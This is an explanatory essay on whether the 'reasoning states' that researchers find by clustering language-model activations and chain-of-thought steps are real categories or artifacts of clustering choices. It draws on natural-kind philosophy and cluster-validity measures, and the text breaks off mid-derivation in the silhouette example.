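# Are the reasoning states found in language models real categories or products of clustering choices?

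## What is a reasoning state, and how do researchers find one?

Reasoning states are groups of similar steps that researchers identify in the reasoning of language models. Typical names are planning, deduction, checking and backtracking. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report between four and several dozen states. It is an open question whether these states are real categories or result from how researchers sort the data.

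Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains a short example. The researchers told Llama-3B, a small open model, that a man named Cameron had flown somewhere because flying was faster than driving. They then asked whether he would next want to buy a ticket, get back on the plane or find a hotel. The model wrote four numbered steps, in which it restated the situation, ruled out the plane, ruled out the ticket and chose the hotel. A reader could fairly easily label the first step "setup" and the last "conclusion", but the middle two are harder to tell apart because both weigh options.

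Researchers can also look for reasoning states in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of stages called layers. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. In small open models, it has between several hundred and several thousand entries. Each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and passages that the model processes in similar ways tend to have activations near each other.

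Clustering algorithms put nearby points like these into the same group. The result is a partition, which means that each point belongs to exactly one group. Many algorithms require the analyst to supply the number of groups, K, and they return K groups whether or not the data contain any gaps. For example, people's heights vary smoothly, but an algorithm given the heights of a thousand adults and K = 5 will still produce five bands, each with an average height. A list of five reasoning states could come about in the same way.

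### From a written trace to a chain of states

Every stage of Yu and colleagues' method involves a choice that another analyst could make differently. They studied three small models, Llama-3B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions from six test sets covering mathematics, common sense and problems that require several facts at once.

The analyst first chooses a unit of text. Yu and colleagues cut each trace wherever the model had written a marker such as "Step 2:", so the steps followed the model's own formatting. Other researchers use single tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) uses whole solutions. The unit limits what a state can be. A group of tokens may capture a piece of algebra a few words long, while a group of whole solutions is closer to a general approach, such as working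 through a finite list of cases.

Researchers next choose which layer of the model to read. Yu and colleagues took activations from the final layer and compressed each token's activation to 128 numbers. Researchers have not agreed on a layer for this kind of work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) read layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, while Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) read layer 15 of the same model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*.

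A step usually contains many tokens, so the analyst needs a way to describe the whole step with one set of numbers. The simplest option is an average. Yu and colleagues chose something more elaborate. They stacked the activations of step $t$ into a matrix $X_t$, with one row per token and 128 columns, and computed the Gram matrix

$$\tilde{G}_t = X_t^{\top} X_t .$$

Each entry of this 128-by-128 matrix is the product of two coordinates, summed over all tokens in the step. The matrix's eigenvalues measure how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along each of its main directions. If all the tokens point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero, while tokens that point in many directions give many eigenvalues of moderate size. Yu and colleagues kept the 64 largest eigenvalues as the description of the step. These show how widely the tokens spread but not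 which directions they point in, so two steps about quite different things can receive the same 64 numbers.

They also wanted each description to reflect what had come before. For this they added the matrices up as the trace went on:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \tilde{G}_t .$$

Adding one Gram matrix to another never lowers an eigenvalue, so none of the 64 numbers can fall from one step to the next within a trace. The description of a step therefore depends partly on how much text the model has already written, regardless of what the step does.

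Yu and colleagues formed the groups with k-means, the most common clustering algorithm. It places K centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They set K to 5. A year later, in *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) described and clustered steps the same way but set K to 7. The papers share four authors, so the different values of K do not come from rival schools of thought.

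Researchers also choose K in other ways. *SARL* (2026), which presents a training method that rewards the structure of a model's reasoning, sets K for mathematical problems at roughly the square root of the number of steps in the response, so a response of 25 steps has about five reasoning functions and one of 100 steps has about ten. Statistical criteria do not always give a single value for K. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the silhouette score often favoured two clusters, while the "elbow", or bend, in a curve of clustering error favoured three. The paper used both values in its analysis.

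The choice of algorithm can matter even more than K. K-means assigns every point to a group, while HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and labels everything else as noise. Okcu and colleagues tried both on sentences that gpt-oss-20b wrote while navigating a small grid world. HDBSCAN produced groups with better local separation but left 77.1% of the sentences as noise. They chose k-means with K = 12 for their main analysis, partly because it covers every sentence. That full coverage is a property of k-means, so it isn't evidence that every sentence belongs to a distinct state. The high noise rate under HDBSCAN does not prove that the sentences form a continuum either, because methods that look for dense regions often struggle in spaces with many dimensions, and this one had 100.

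Once each step has a cluster number, a trace becomes a sequence such as 3, 1, 4, 0, 2. Yu and colleagues modelled these sequences as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They estimated the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ by counting:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} C_{ij'}},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the number of times that $j$ directly followed $i$. As a check, they generated artificial ten-step sequences from these probabilities and compared the average position of each cluster with its average position in real traces. The order of the clusters matched perfectly in seven of nine combinations of model and test set. The positions themselves matched less well. Llama's latest cluster on social questions had an average position of 3.88 in the artificial sequences and 6.47 in the real ones. In any case, they had estimated the probabilities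 from the same kind of sequences that they then compared, so the check bears on the Markov chain and says little about whether the five clusters are the right ones.

Finally, Yu and colleagues named the clusters by reading the steps in each one and summarising them by hand. Another reader of the same steps might well have swapped two of the names. "Answer Synthesis", which usually comes third, is described as matching each option to the context, while "Detailed Option Evaluation", which usually comes last, is described as drawing the reasoning together into a conclusion.

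Yu and colleagues support their interpretation by pointing out that the clusters appear in a sensible order, with setup early and synthesis late. But k-means may have mainly sorted the steps by how far into the answer they came, which the running sum of Gram matrices makes easy to do. For Llama, the five clusters had average positions of 1.16, 1.58, 2.14, 3.09 and 6.47 on questions about social situations, and 1.17, 1.56, 2.06, 3.15 and 6.50 on school arithmetic. Sorting by position would explain why the averages are so close on two reasoning tasks that have little in common. Alternatively, both tasks may really pass through the same phases at the same pace. Clustering each step on its own Gram matrix, without the running sum, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

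### Mixtures, switching systems and dictionaries

K-means draws a hard border between groups. A mixture model instead describes the data as drawn from several overlapping bell-shaped distributions, with density

$$p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, \Sigma_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of the data that comes from group $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the centre and spread of that group. Each point receives a probability for every group, so a borderline step can be 60% one state and 40% another. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a mixture model to sentence-level data and settled on four states, which they call regimes.

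A switching dynamical system brings in time. It assumes a hidden state $s_t$ that selects, at each step, one of K simple rules for moving the data forward:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed activation and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Two steps share a state if the same rule describes what follows them, even when the steps themselves look different. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used such a system and found averages of 4.65 to 5.80 "effective" states in models trained for reasoning, a figure that need not be a whole number because it gives less weight to states that a model seldom enters.

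A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Several directions can be active in the same step, so the result is a partition only if the analyst keeps just the strongest one. The analyst also sets the size of the dictionary. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, selected dictionaries of 5 to 15 directions for nine reasoning models, including a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained a dictionary of 2,048 directions on that same model. Venhoff and colleagues kept the dictionary small to match the number of reasoning mechanisms they expected, while Zhang and colleagues wanted many directions in which to look for particular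 behaviours such as reflection. The two sizes are therefore not competing estimates of the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues also describe reasoning behaviours in general as "fluid, overlapping" and hard to label at scale, which is somewhat at odds with the idea of a short list of states.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu obtained a much finer division. They trained a small network to compress everything that gpt-oss-20b had processed up to a given token into a set of 128 numbers that helps predict the next set. They used k-means to sort these sets into 64 clusters, then merged neighbouring clusters into 12 larger groups, including problem setup, symbolic manipulation, verification and case analysis. They describe 64 and 12 as "a practical operating point", chosen to make the names meaningful and the results readable, and note that other values would give a finer or coarser set of categories.

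When Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the same clustering and merging to the raw activations from the same layer, the groups changed from token to token and mostly followed individual words. Phases of reasoning appeared only after the compression step. They regard this as an advantage of their method, and it is one for producing a readable account of a trace. But it also means that the states depend on how the analyst represents the activations before clustering, as well as on the model, the layer and the clustering algorithm.

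Ustaomeroglu and Qu had another language model, GPT-5.4, name each cluster. They gave it up to 100 clear examples, in which the tokens were closer to their own cluster's centre than to the next closest by a similarity margin of at least 0.15, and up to 50 less clear ones. In the five groups whose figures appear in the published prompt, the average margin was only about 0.08 to 0.10. The names therefore rely heavily on examples that are clearer than usual, and may fit ordinary ones less well.

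### States that researchers define in advance

Some researchers skip clustering and begin with a list. Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, treat a trace as a path through a finite-state machine, a standard device in computer science that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them. Their six states are:

- initialisation, where the model restates or sets up the problem
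- deduction, where it calculates or draws inferences
- augmentation, where it recalls a fact, tests an example, makes a plan or tries another route
- uncertainty estimation, where it expresses doubt
- backtracking, where it returns to an earlier step or rereads the question
- final conclusion.

The list draws on the work of the mathematician George Pólya, who in 1945 divided problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Shahariar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the traces of three reasoning models on 30 competition mathematics problems and 50 science questions, once by sentence and once by paragraph, then merged consecutive steps with the same label. The choice of unit greatly changed the resulting paths. On the mathematics problems, traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 226 states with sentence labels and 80 with paragraph labels.

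Two human raters reviewed a tenth of the labels, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This is good evidence that people can apply the six labels consistently, but it is not evidence that there are six states, since people can also agree on where to draw the line between "tall" and "medium". GPT-4o-mini had only those six labels to choose from, so all the models were bound to show the same six-state structure. Shahariar and colleagues nevertheless take this shared structure as confirmation of the framework.

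The 2025 paper describes the text that models produce and makes no claim about their internal mechanisms. In a later version under the same title for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues add that the states can be captured in the model's internal activations. That would mean the activations contain information about the labels, but not necessarily that they fall into six separate groups. Similarly, a thermometer can show whether a day is warm even though there is no gap between warm and cool temperatures.

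*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list, with five groups (analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection) and seventeen subcategories taken from work on logic, education and human psychology. Reflection, for example, divides into checking one's work, imagining alternatives, explaining an error and changing strategy. Of the 277,534 steps in the study, human experts labelled 9,841 and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the rest.

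Chen and colleagues used paragraphs as steps and found that 82.2% of them received exactly one label. They cite this as support for their choice of unit, and it suggests that a paragraph is usually about one thing. But a partition requires every item to belong to exactly one group, and more than one paragraph in six did not. Splitting the traces into sentences instead produced about 1.63 times as many units, with broadly similar patterns of behaviour. Kappa between the machine's labels and the experts' was 0.811 over all labels together but 0.594 when each category counted equally, because the machine did worse on rare categories such as imagining alternatives and explaining errors.

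Chen and colleagues present the seventeen subcategories as a useful level of detail and say that they do not regard them as "the unique decomposition of machine reasoning".

### How many states are there?

The table below lists the reported counts. "Discovered" means that an algorithm formed the groups from the data, although the analyst may have chosen how many groups to form.

| Study | Unit | Method | Discovered or defined in advance | Number of states |
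|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Numbered step | Gram-matrix eigenvalues, k-means | Discovered | 5 |
| Wei and colleagues | Step | Gram-matrix eigenvalues, k-means | Discovered | 7 |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Sentence | Mixture model, then switching system | Discovered | 4 |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Sentence | Switching dynamical system | Discovered | 4.65 to 5.80 effective states in reasoning models |
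| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence | Sparse autoencoder | Discovered | 5 to 15, depending on the model |
| Okcu and colleagues | Sentence | k-means | Discovered | 12, without names |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Token | Learned compression, k-means, merging | Discovered | 64 clusters in 12 groups |
| Goudarzi and colleagues | Whole solution | k-means | Discovered | Between 5 and 12, chosen separately for each model and problem source |
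| Shahariar and colleagues | Sentence and paragraph | Labels from a language model | Defined in advance | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Paragraph | Labels from experts and a language model | Defined in advance | 17 subcategories in 5 groups |

Different counts need not contradict each other. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's 64 clusters are subdivisions of their 12 groups, so there is no need to decide which level is the real one. Which level is better depends on the purpose. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that "suggestion", one of their five broad groups, occurred about equally often in successful and unsuccessful traces, but two of its subcategories, forming hypotheses and recalling analogies, differed between the two, which an analysis limited to the five groups would have missed.

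Two partitions can also conflict, with neither being a finer version of the other. For example, one analyst might group "Let me check that 12 × 7 is 84" with other instances of checking, while another groups it with other instances of arithmetic. This can happen even if both analysts have six groups, so the number of states in two studies doesn't show whether their groupings are compatible.

Okcu and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between their twelve activation clusters and labels that a language model had given 20,366 sentences. The labels described each sentence's function, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between clusters and labels was 0.131, on a scale from 0 for unrelated partitions to 1 for identical ones. It would have been much higher if the clusters were finer divisions of the labelled functions. Some of the mismatch may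 come from errors in the labels, which were unreliable for sentences about checking. Still, the overlap was weak enough that the researchers referred to the clusters by number and did not treat them as meaningful categories.

No such comparison exists for most pairs of studies in the table. Their models, problems and units all differ, so readers cannot tell from the counts alone whether two teams found the same structure at different levels of detail or drew the boundaries between states in different places.

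A researcher who says that a model has, for example, five reasoning states could be making one or more of three claims. A separation claim is that few or no steps lie between the groups. A uniqueness claim is that this partition into five is better than all its rivals. A causal claim is that the steps in a group share a mechanism and that a step's group affects what the model does next. Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the others. For example, five well-separated groups could have no effect on the answer, while a smooth scale of confidence with no groups could have a large effect. For all three claims, researchers have to ask whether a different but equally reasonable analyst would have found the same states from the same traces.

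## What would make a reasoning state a natural kind?

In philosophy, a "natural kind" is a grouping that reflects structure in the world rather than an observer's arbitrary choice. Chemical elements are the standard example. The term dates from the nineteenth century, when the logician John Venn used it to discuss the work of John Stuart Mill. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, calls the word "natural" unfortunate because it has several opposites, including "artificial", "social" and "arbitrary", and only the last is the intended contrast. Atoms of uranium-238 form a natural kind, but atoms of elements whose English names begin with "b" do not, even though they share that feature.

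Some philosophers study natural kinds mainly to understand how words such as "water" refer to things. Crane (2021), in *Two approaches to natural kinds*, separates this project from the one in philosophy of science, where kinds are categories that support inference and explanation. The question of whether reasoning states are natural kinds belongs to the second project.

The central idea is projectibility, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Khalidi's definition, a category P is projectible relative to a property Q if "x is P" gives good inductive grounds for "x is Q". A chemist who knows that a sample is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin. If she knows only that an object weighs one kilogram, she can infer only trivial facts, such as that it weighs less than two kilograms.

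The same test applies to a cluster of reasoning steps. Knowing that a step belongs to a "checking" cluster should let an analyst infer something that the clustering procedure did not build in, such as whether the model is about to correct an earlier result. Yu and colleagues' clusters predict how early a step occurs, but the running sum they used put some of that information into the data. To that extent, the prediction only recovers what was built in, like inferring "less than two kilograms" from "one kilogram".

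The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar circularity in psychology. If researchers define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, nobody can ask whether the test measures intelligence. A reasoning state defined as "whatever falls in cluster 3" has the same problem until researchers find another property that its members share.

Projectibility also requires more than a good fit to past data. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first observed after that date to be blue. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, stresses that the inference to "all emeralds are green" has the same logical form as the inference to "all emeralds are grue", so we can't tell from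 logic alone which categories to trust.

Projectibility also comes in degrees. Magnus discusses the philosopher Paul Griffiths's proposal to rate categories by force, meaning how reliable their predictions are, and scope, meaning how widely they apply. A category can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, one cluster might predict errors almost perfectly, but only for one model doing school arithmetic, while a correction might be only slightly more likely after a state in a broad "checking" category, but in every model. It isn't obvious how to decide which category is more natural.

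### Essences, property clusters and causes

Philosophers disagree about what in the world makes a category projectible. Essentialists hold that every natural kind has a set of essential properties. Khalidi lists four conditions that they often place on these properties:

- they are necessary and sufficient for membership of the kind
- they belong to the kind in every possible world where it exists
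- they are intrinsic, so they do not depend on relations to other things
- they concern microscopic structure.

Electrons meet all four conditions, since anything with a certain mass, charge and spin is an electron. Backtracking does not clearly meet the third, because a step counts as backtracking when the model returns to something it wrote earlier, which is a relation between two steps. An essentialist would need to find an internal feature shared by all backtracking steps and no others.

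Biological species cause similar difficulties for essentialism. Many philosophers of biology hold that no set of intrinsic properties belongs to all and only the members of a species, and common ancestry is a relation, not an intrinsic property. Khalidi objects that essentialism would exclude most of the categories scientists use outside physics and chemistry, and that it does not explain why the properties of a kind occur together.

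The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account in the 1980s. On his view, a natural kind is a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member may lack a few of the properties. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which applies Boyd's idea to the evaluation of AI systems, uses species as its main example. Reproduction, shared ancestry and adaptation to a niche keep the properties of a species together, even though hybrids and mutations blur its boundaries.

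Backtracking could be a kind in this sense. Backtracking steps might tend to contain words like "wait", refer to an earlier line, follow a drop in the model's confidence and lead to a changed answer. Even if few of them had all four features, the steps would form a homeostatic cluster provided that some process inside the model tended to produce the features together. They would not if the features occurred together only because a researcher had searched for steps containing "wait" and kept the ones that fitted the rest of the description.

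Boyd's account does not cover every kind. Khalidi points out that, as far as we know, an electron contains no mechanism that holds its properties together. Different mechanisms can also support the same kind. Chromosomes mainly determine sex in humans, while temperature often does so in reptiles, yet biologists use "male" and "female" for both. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* (2014) that being a homeostatic property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. Boyd himself wrote in his final paper on the subject that not all natural kinds are such clusters.

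Khalidi's own account keeps the emphasis on causes but drops the requirement for a mechanism. He calls himself a naturalist, meaning that he takes science as a fallible guide to what kinds there are. In the categories scientists use, one mechanism may produce all the properties, one property may cause the next, or two properties may sustain each other. Any of these causal patterns can make a category projectible.

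This account suits reasoning states better than the other two. Two models might backtrack through quite different internal processes, but backtracking could still be one functional kind, whose members play the same causal role. States could also qualify by forming a causal chain, for instance if doubt led a model to reread the question and rereading led it to correct a mistake.

*From Checklists to Clusters* also distinguishes two levels at which human abilities cluster. Memory and reasoning go together within a person because of how brains develop, and across a population partly because of schooling. Researchers who study reasoning states face a similar choice of level, because features that go together across one model's reasoning steps may not go together across many models.

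### Several sound classifications, or only conventions?

Pluralists hold that one domain can have several sound classifications. Magnus gives the example of a pig, which scientists can describe as a collection of molecules, cells or metabolic systems. None of these descriptions is more natural than the others. The philosopher John Dupré goes further, arguing that there are countless real ways to divide up the world and that they often cut across each other. He calls this view promiscuous realism. He argues that even within biology there are several legitimate ways to sort organisms into species.

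A reasoning step could likewise belong to two kinds at once. If a step checks a multiplication, classifying it as "checking" might help predict whether the model will change its answer, and classifying it as "arithmetic" might help predict whether a calculator would have been useful. If both predictions held up, both classifications would be right.

Pluralists can still reject many classifications, because each one has to support inferences of its own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions the category "round and green things", which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, but its members share nothing beyond being round and green.

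Conventionalists think that classifications reflect the purposes of the people who make them, and that no classification is more natural than another. Khalidi illustrates this with diagrams of beef cuts. American and British butchers divide the same animal differently, and it would be odd to ask which division is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) distinguishes weak from strong conventionalism. Weak conventionalists, perhaps including John Locke, allow that real divisions may exist but doubt that scientists have found them. Strong conventionalists, such as the sociologist Steve Woolgar, deny that any exist. The weak form is a fairly plausible view of reasoning states at present. Models may well have real states, but k-means is not a reliable way to discover them when the analyst chooses K.

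Realists reply to the strong form that if scientific categories did not match real divisions, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they support so many accurate predictions and working technologies. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied instead that people can invent a category and then find out whether it has any members. For example, paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and investigators found many real cases. In the 1990s, British investigators looked into reports of satanic ritual abuse, but an independent commission concluded that the evidence substantiated none of the charges.

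The strength of the argument from success depends on how much success a category has had. It strongly supports the chemical elements, which chemists have used to make accurate predictions for two centuries. Researchers have studied most reasoning states in one or two papers, so the argument supports these states much less.

### Kinds without sharp edges, and sharp edges without kinds

Some essentialists think natural kinds must have sharp boundaries. The philosopher Brian Ellis argued that if one kind merged gradually into another, we would have to draw the line between them, and the distinction would be ours rather than nature's. Chemical elements pass his test. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between.

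Magnus replies that Ellis assumes our words must be more precise than the things they describe. If a boundary in nature is vague, an accurate description of it will be vague too. A natural kind only needs a real difference between its clear members and its clear non-members. Colloids, for example, are mixtures such as paint, blood and mayonnaise, in which small particles of one material are spread through another. Chemists define the particles as measuring "roughly" between one nanometre and one micrometre. Mixtures with smaller particles are solutions, but no exact size separates the two. A chemist who knows that a mixture is a colloid can still infer that its particles will stay suspended.

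Some philosophers reject this reply and would drop the concept of a natural kind altogether because so many boundaries are fuzzy, as Serpico and Guala (2025) report in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*. Serpico and Guala suggest that some continua appear only because researchers look at a single moment. For example, body mass index varies smoothly across a population, but two people with the same middling value may be on different paths, one of them towards severe obesity that is hard to reverse. Two reasoning steps with similar activations could also lead to different later states, and clustering single steps would miss this difference.

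A group can also be clearly separated from others without being a natural kind. Suppose a model begins some of its sentences with a bullet point. If the activation at the bullet dominated the numbers that describe each sentence, these sentences would form a tight cluster far from the others. But one of them might recall a formula, another express doubt and another state the answer. An analyst who knew that a sentence was in the cluster could infer only that it began with a bullet. This is a practical risk, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu's clusters of raw activations mostly followed individual words.

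The table below shows that separation and projectibility can occur in any combination.

| | Projectible | Not projectible |
|---|---|---|
| **Separated** | Chemical elements: no atom lies between chlorine and argon, and an atom's element predicts how it will react | Sentences that share only a formatting token: the cluster is tight, but its members have nothing else in common |
| **Not separated** | Colloids: they shade into solutions, but their particles stay suspended | Objects that weigh about one kilogram: weights vary smoothly, and little else follows from them |

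New evidence can change how a category is classified. If sentences with bullets usually turned out to summarise finished work, the formatting cluster would be at least weakly projectible after all. An analyst would have to establish that by studying what the sentences do, because the tightness of the cluster is not evidence for it.

### Do "true clusters" depend on the purpose?

Statisticians have a similar dispute about conventions. Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that data alone cannot determine which clusters are true, because the answer also depends on what researchers want the clusters for and how they define a cluster.

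Hennig lists thirteen features that people may want clusters to have, such as small distances within each cluster, gaps between clusters, stability and a low number of clusters. Some of these conflict. When data form a ball surrounded by a wide, empty gap and then a ring, the largest distances are between points on opposite sides of the ring. A researcher who wants the members of each cluster to be similar therefore has good reason not to treat the ring as one cluster, even though a gap separates it from the ball. Authors often use this example to illustrate the supposed failure of k-means, which does not separate the ball from the ring when set to find two clusters.

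Even knowing exactly how the data arose would not always settle the number of clusters. Hennig describes data drawn from five overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Their combined density has only four peaks, and a suitable density cut-off leaves three separate dense regions. The data can therefore correctly be said to have five, four or three clusters, depending on how a cluster is defined. K-means with K = 5 also gives five groups, but they don't match the groups of points drawn from each distribution. Hennig argues that this partition could also count as true if the aim were to represent every point by the centre of its group.

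Real categories may also fail to show up as clusters. Hennig's example is an attitude survey in which men and women give similar answers. Sex would still be a real category, even though these questions do not reveal it. Similarly, if checking steps formed no cluster in the activations at one layer, checking could still be a real state that is visible elsewhere.

Researchers with what Hennig calls realist aims want to discover structure that exists regardless of their plans, while those with constructive aims want a convenient way to divide up the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's "practical operating point" of 64 clusters in 12 groups serves a constructive aim, much like the "practical kinds" that some writers on psychiatry defend. It would be unfair to criticise such a partition for not being unique, and a mistake to cite it as a discovery of how many states a model has.

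Even if reasoning states depend on researchers' interests, they aren't necessarily a matter of taste. Khalidi thinks that philosophers often move too quickly from the claim that a classification depends on interests to the claim that it isn't real. For example, a researcher may choose to look for groups of steps that predict wrong final answers, but whether a given partition predicts wrong answers in new traces is not up to her.

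Hennig would accept much of this. He borrows from the philosopher Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will, and he wants researchers to let it influence their results. They should state what they mean by a cluster and choose variables because they are relevant, not because they produce a favoured result. If they change the method after seeing the data, they will normally need to confirm the result on new data. Unlike traditional realists, Hennig asks scientists to agree that a classification is legitimate and useful, but doesn't require it to be the only one.

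*Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostat* argues that human interests remain part of an account of kinds even when philosophers replace Boyd's mechanisms with causal networks. Leaving out causes altogether does not help, because the resulting account cannot explain why some scientific inferences work.

In practice, Khalidi's reply applies only to researchers who choose their question before they see the results. If an analyst tries several layers, algorithms and values of K, then reports whichever combination gives the most readable groups, her interests have shaped the answer as well as the question.

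### Can a manufactured system contain natural kinds?

Magnus argues that philosophers of science should not use the term "natural kind" in a way that excludes artifacts, although he notes that psychologists often do. On his view, a reasoning state in a language model could be a natural kind even though engineers chose the model's architecture, training data and rewards, and could have chosen differently.

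Magnus points out that people who learn to drive in one car can usually drive another, so "car" is projectible to some degree. Specific models support more inferences. For example, the philosopher Ruth Millikan observed that the fenders of a 1969 Plymouth Valiant tend to rust if the owner keeps it outdoors, while the body lasts much better. He also cites dogs, which breeders shaped through centuries of selection but biologists classify as a subspecies alongside wolves. Darmstadtium, element 110, is an even clearer case. Scientists first produced it in the 1990s and had made fewer than a hundred atoms by the time Magnus was writing, but its structure and decay follow from ordinary physics. Even Ellis, with his strict requirements, would accept it as a natural kind.

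For Magnus, objects made by people can form a natural kind, but the grouping must not be a whim of the person classifying them. This seems right for language models. Engineers who build a model still have to investigate whether its backtracking steps share a cause, as a biologist would with an animal.

In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomed Boyd's theory of clusters but resisted treating categories of people as natural kinds. He later described categories whose members exist partly because people believe in the category. Something similar could happen with reasoning states. If developers rewarded a model for steps that fit a list of states, its traces would probably come to match the list. The states would then be real regularities, but researchers would learn from them about that training method and little about how other models reason.

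A state found in a single model may be like the Valiant's rusting fenders, which are real and predictable but specific to one product. To find out, researchers have to test the same category in models from other developers.

### Three claims that can come apart

A natural kind in Khalidi's sense must be projectible because of how its properties are causally connected. It does not have to be sharply separated from other kinds or belong to the only good classification. Different evidence is therefore needed to show that reasoning states are separate, that only one classification of them is good, and that their properties are causally connected in this way. An imaginary model that solves arithmetic problems shows how any one of these claims can be true without the others.

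**Separation** requires only gaps between the groups. Suppose the model begins some steps with a dash, some with an asterisk and the rest with an ordinary word. An analyst could sort the steps into two groups, marked and unmarked, or into three groups by symbol, and might find clear gaps either way, so neither partition would be the only good one. The symbols might also be unrelated to what the model writes next. To test for separation, researchers need to count the steps that fall between the groups and compare the result with a null model, which is simulated data with no groups.

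**Uniqueness**, as Hennig's argument implies, has to mean that one partition is better than its rivals for a stated purpose. Suppose the lengths of a model's steps vary smoothly, and a team wants to store one typical step for each group. Every extra group costs money, and so does every step that differs from its stored example. One number of groups and one set of cut-offs could then cost less than any other, even though the lengths have no gaps and the long steps share no mechanism. Researchers can test for uniqueness by comparing rival partitions of the same traces on a criterion they fixed beforehand. Stability, or how reliably a partition recurs, is weaker evidence because an arbitrary method can also give the same result every time.

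**The causal claim** requires the steps in a state to share a mechanism that affects later steps, but it doesn't require gaps between states. Suppose the model has an internal signal that grows as its current result moves further from an earlier estimate, and a stronger signal makes it more likely to go back and recalculate. Steps with a strong signal would then share a cause and an effect. But many steps would lie close to any cut-off between "strong" and "weak", and a slightly different cut-off would work about as well.

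Researchers can help test the causal claim by predicting properties that weren't used in the clustering, especially on new problems and new models. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, sets a demanding standard of this type for different distinctions, about how language models and their tools correct errors. Those distinctions should predict performance on new combinations of tasks and tools without adjusting the concepts. Even if the predictions succeed, something else could cause both the group and the outcome. For example, hard problems might produce both a strong signal and more recalculation. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the signal directly while keeping the problem the same, and see whether the model recalculates more often.

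## Does a high cluster score show that the groups are separate?

Researchers often support claims about reasoning states with a cluster validity index, which measures how compact the clusters are and how far apart they lie. A high score alone does not show that the groups are separate, because data with no gaps can also score well. How much a score shows depends on the null model that researchers compare it with.

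### How the silhouette works

A common index is the silhouette, which Rousseeuw (1987) introduced in *Silhouettes* to distinguish objects well inside their cluster from those somewhere in between. For each point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and let $b(i)$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}} .$$

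Scores run from -1 to 1. A point scores 0.5 if it is twice as far from the next cluster as from its own, and 0 if it is equally far from both. A negative score means the point is closer to another cluster than to its own. Most studies report only the average over all points. Under a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.25 indicates weak structure, above 0.5 reasonable structure and above 0.7 strong structure.

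Two older indices also compare the spread within clusters with the separation between them. The Calinski-Harabasz index divides the variation between cluster centres by the variation within clusters and adjusts for the number of points and clusters. Higher values are better. The Davies-Bouldin index takes each pair of clusters, adds their average spreads and divides by the distance between their centres. It then averages the highest result for each cluster, so lower values are better.

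All three indices compare distances within clusters to distances between clusters, and none measures whether there is an empty region between them. Cutting almost any spread-out data into compact pieces makes the distances within pieces smaller than the distances between them.

### A good score with no gap

Suppose a large number of points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and an analyst cuts the line at 0.5. There is no gap at 0.5 or anywhere else. For a point at position $x$ in the left half, the two average distances are

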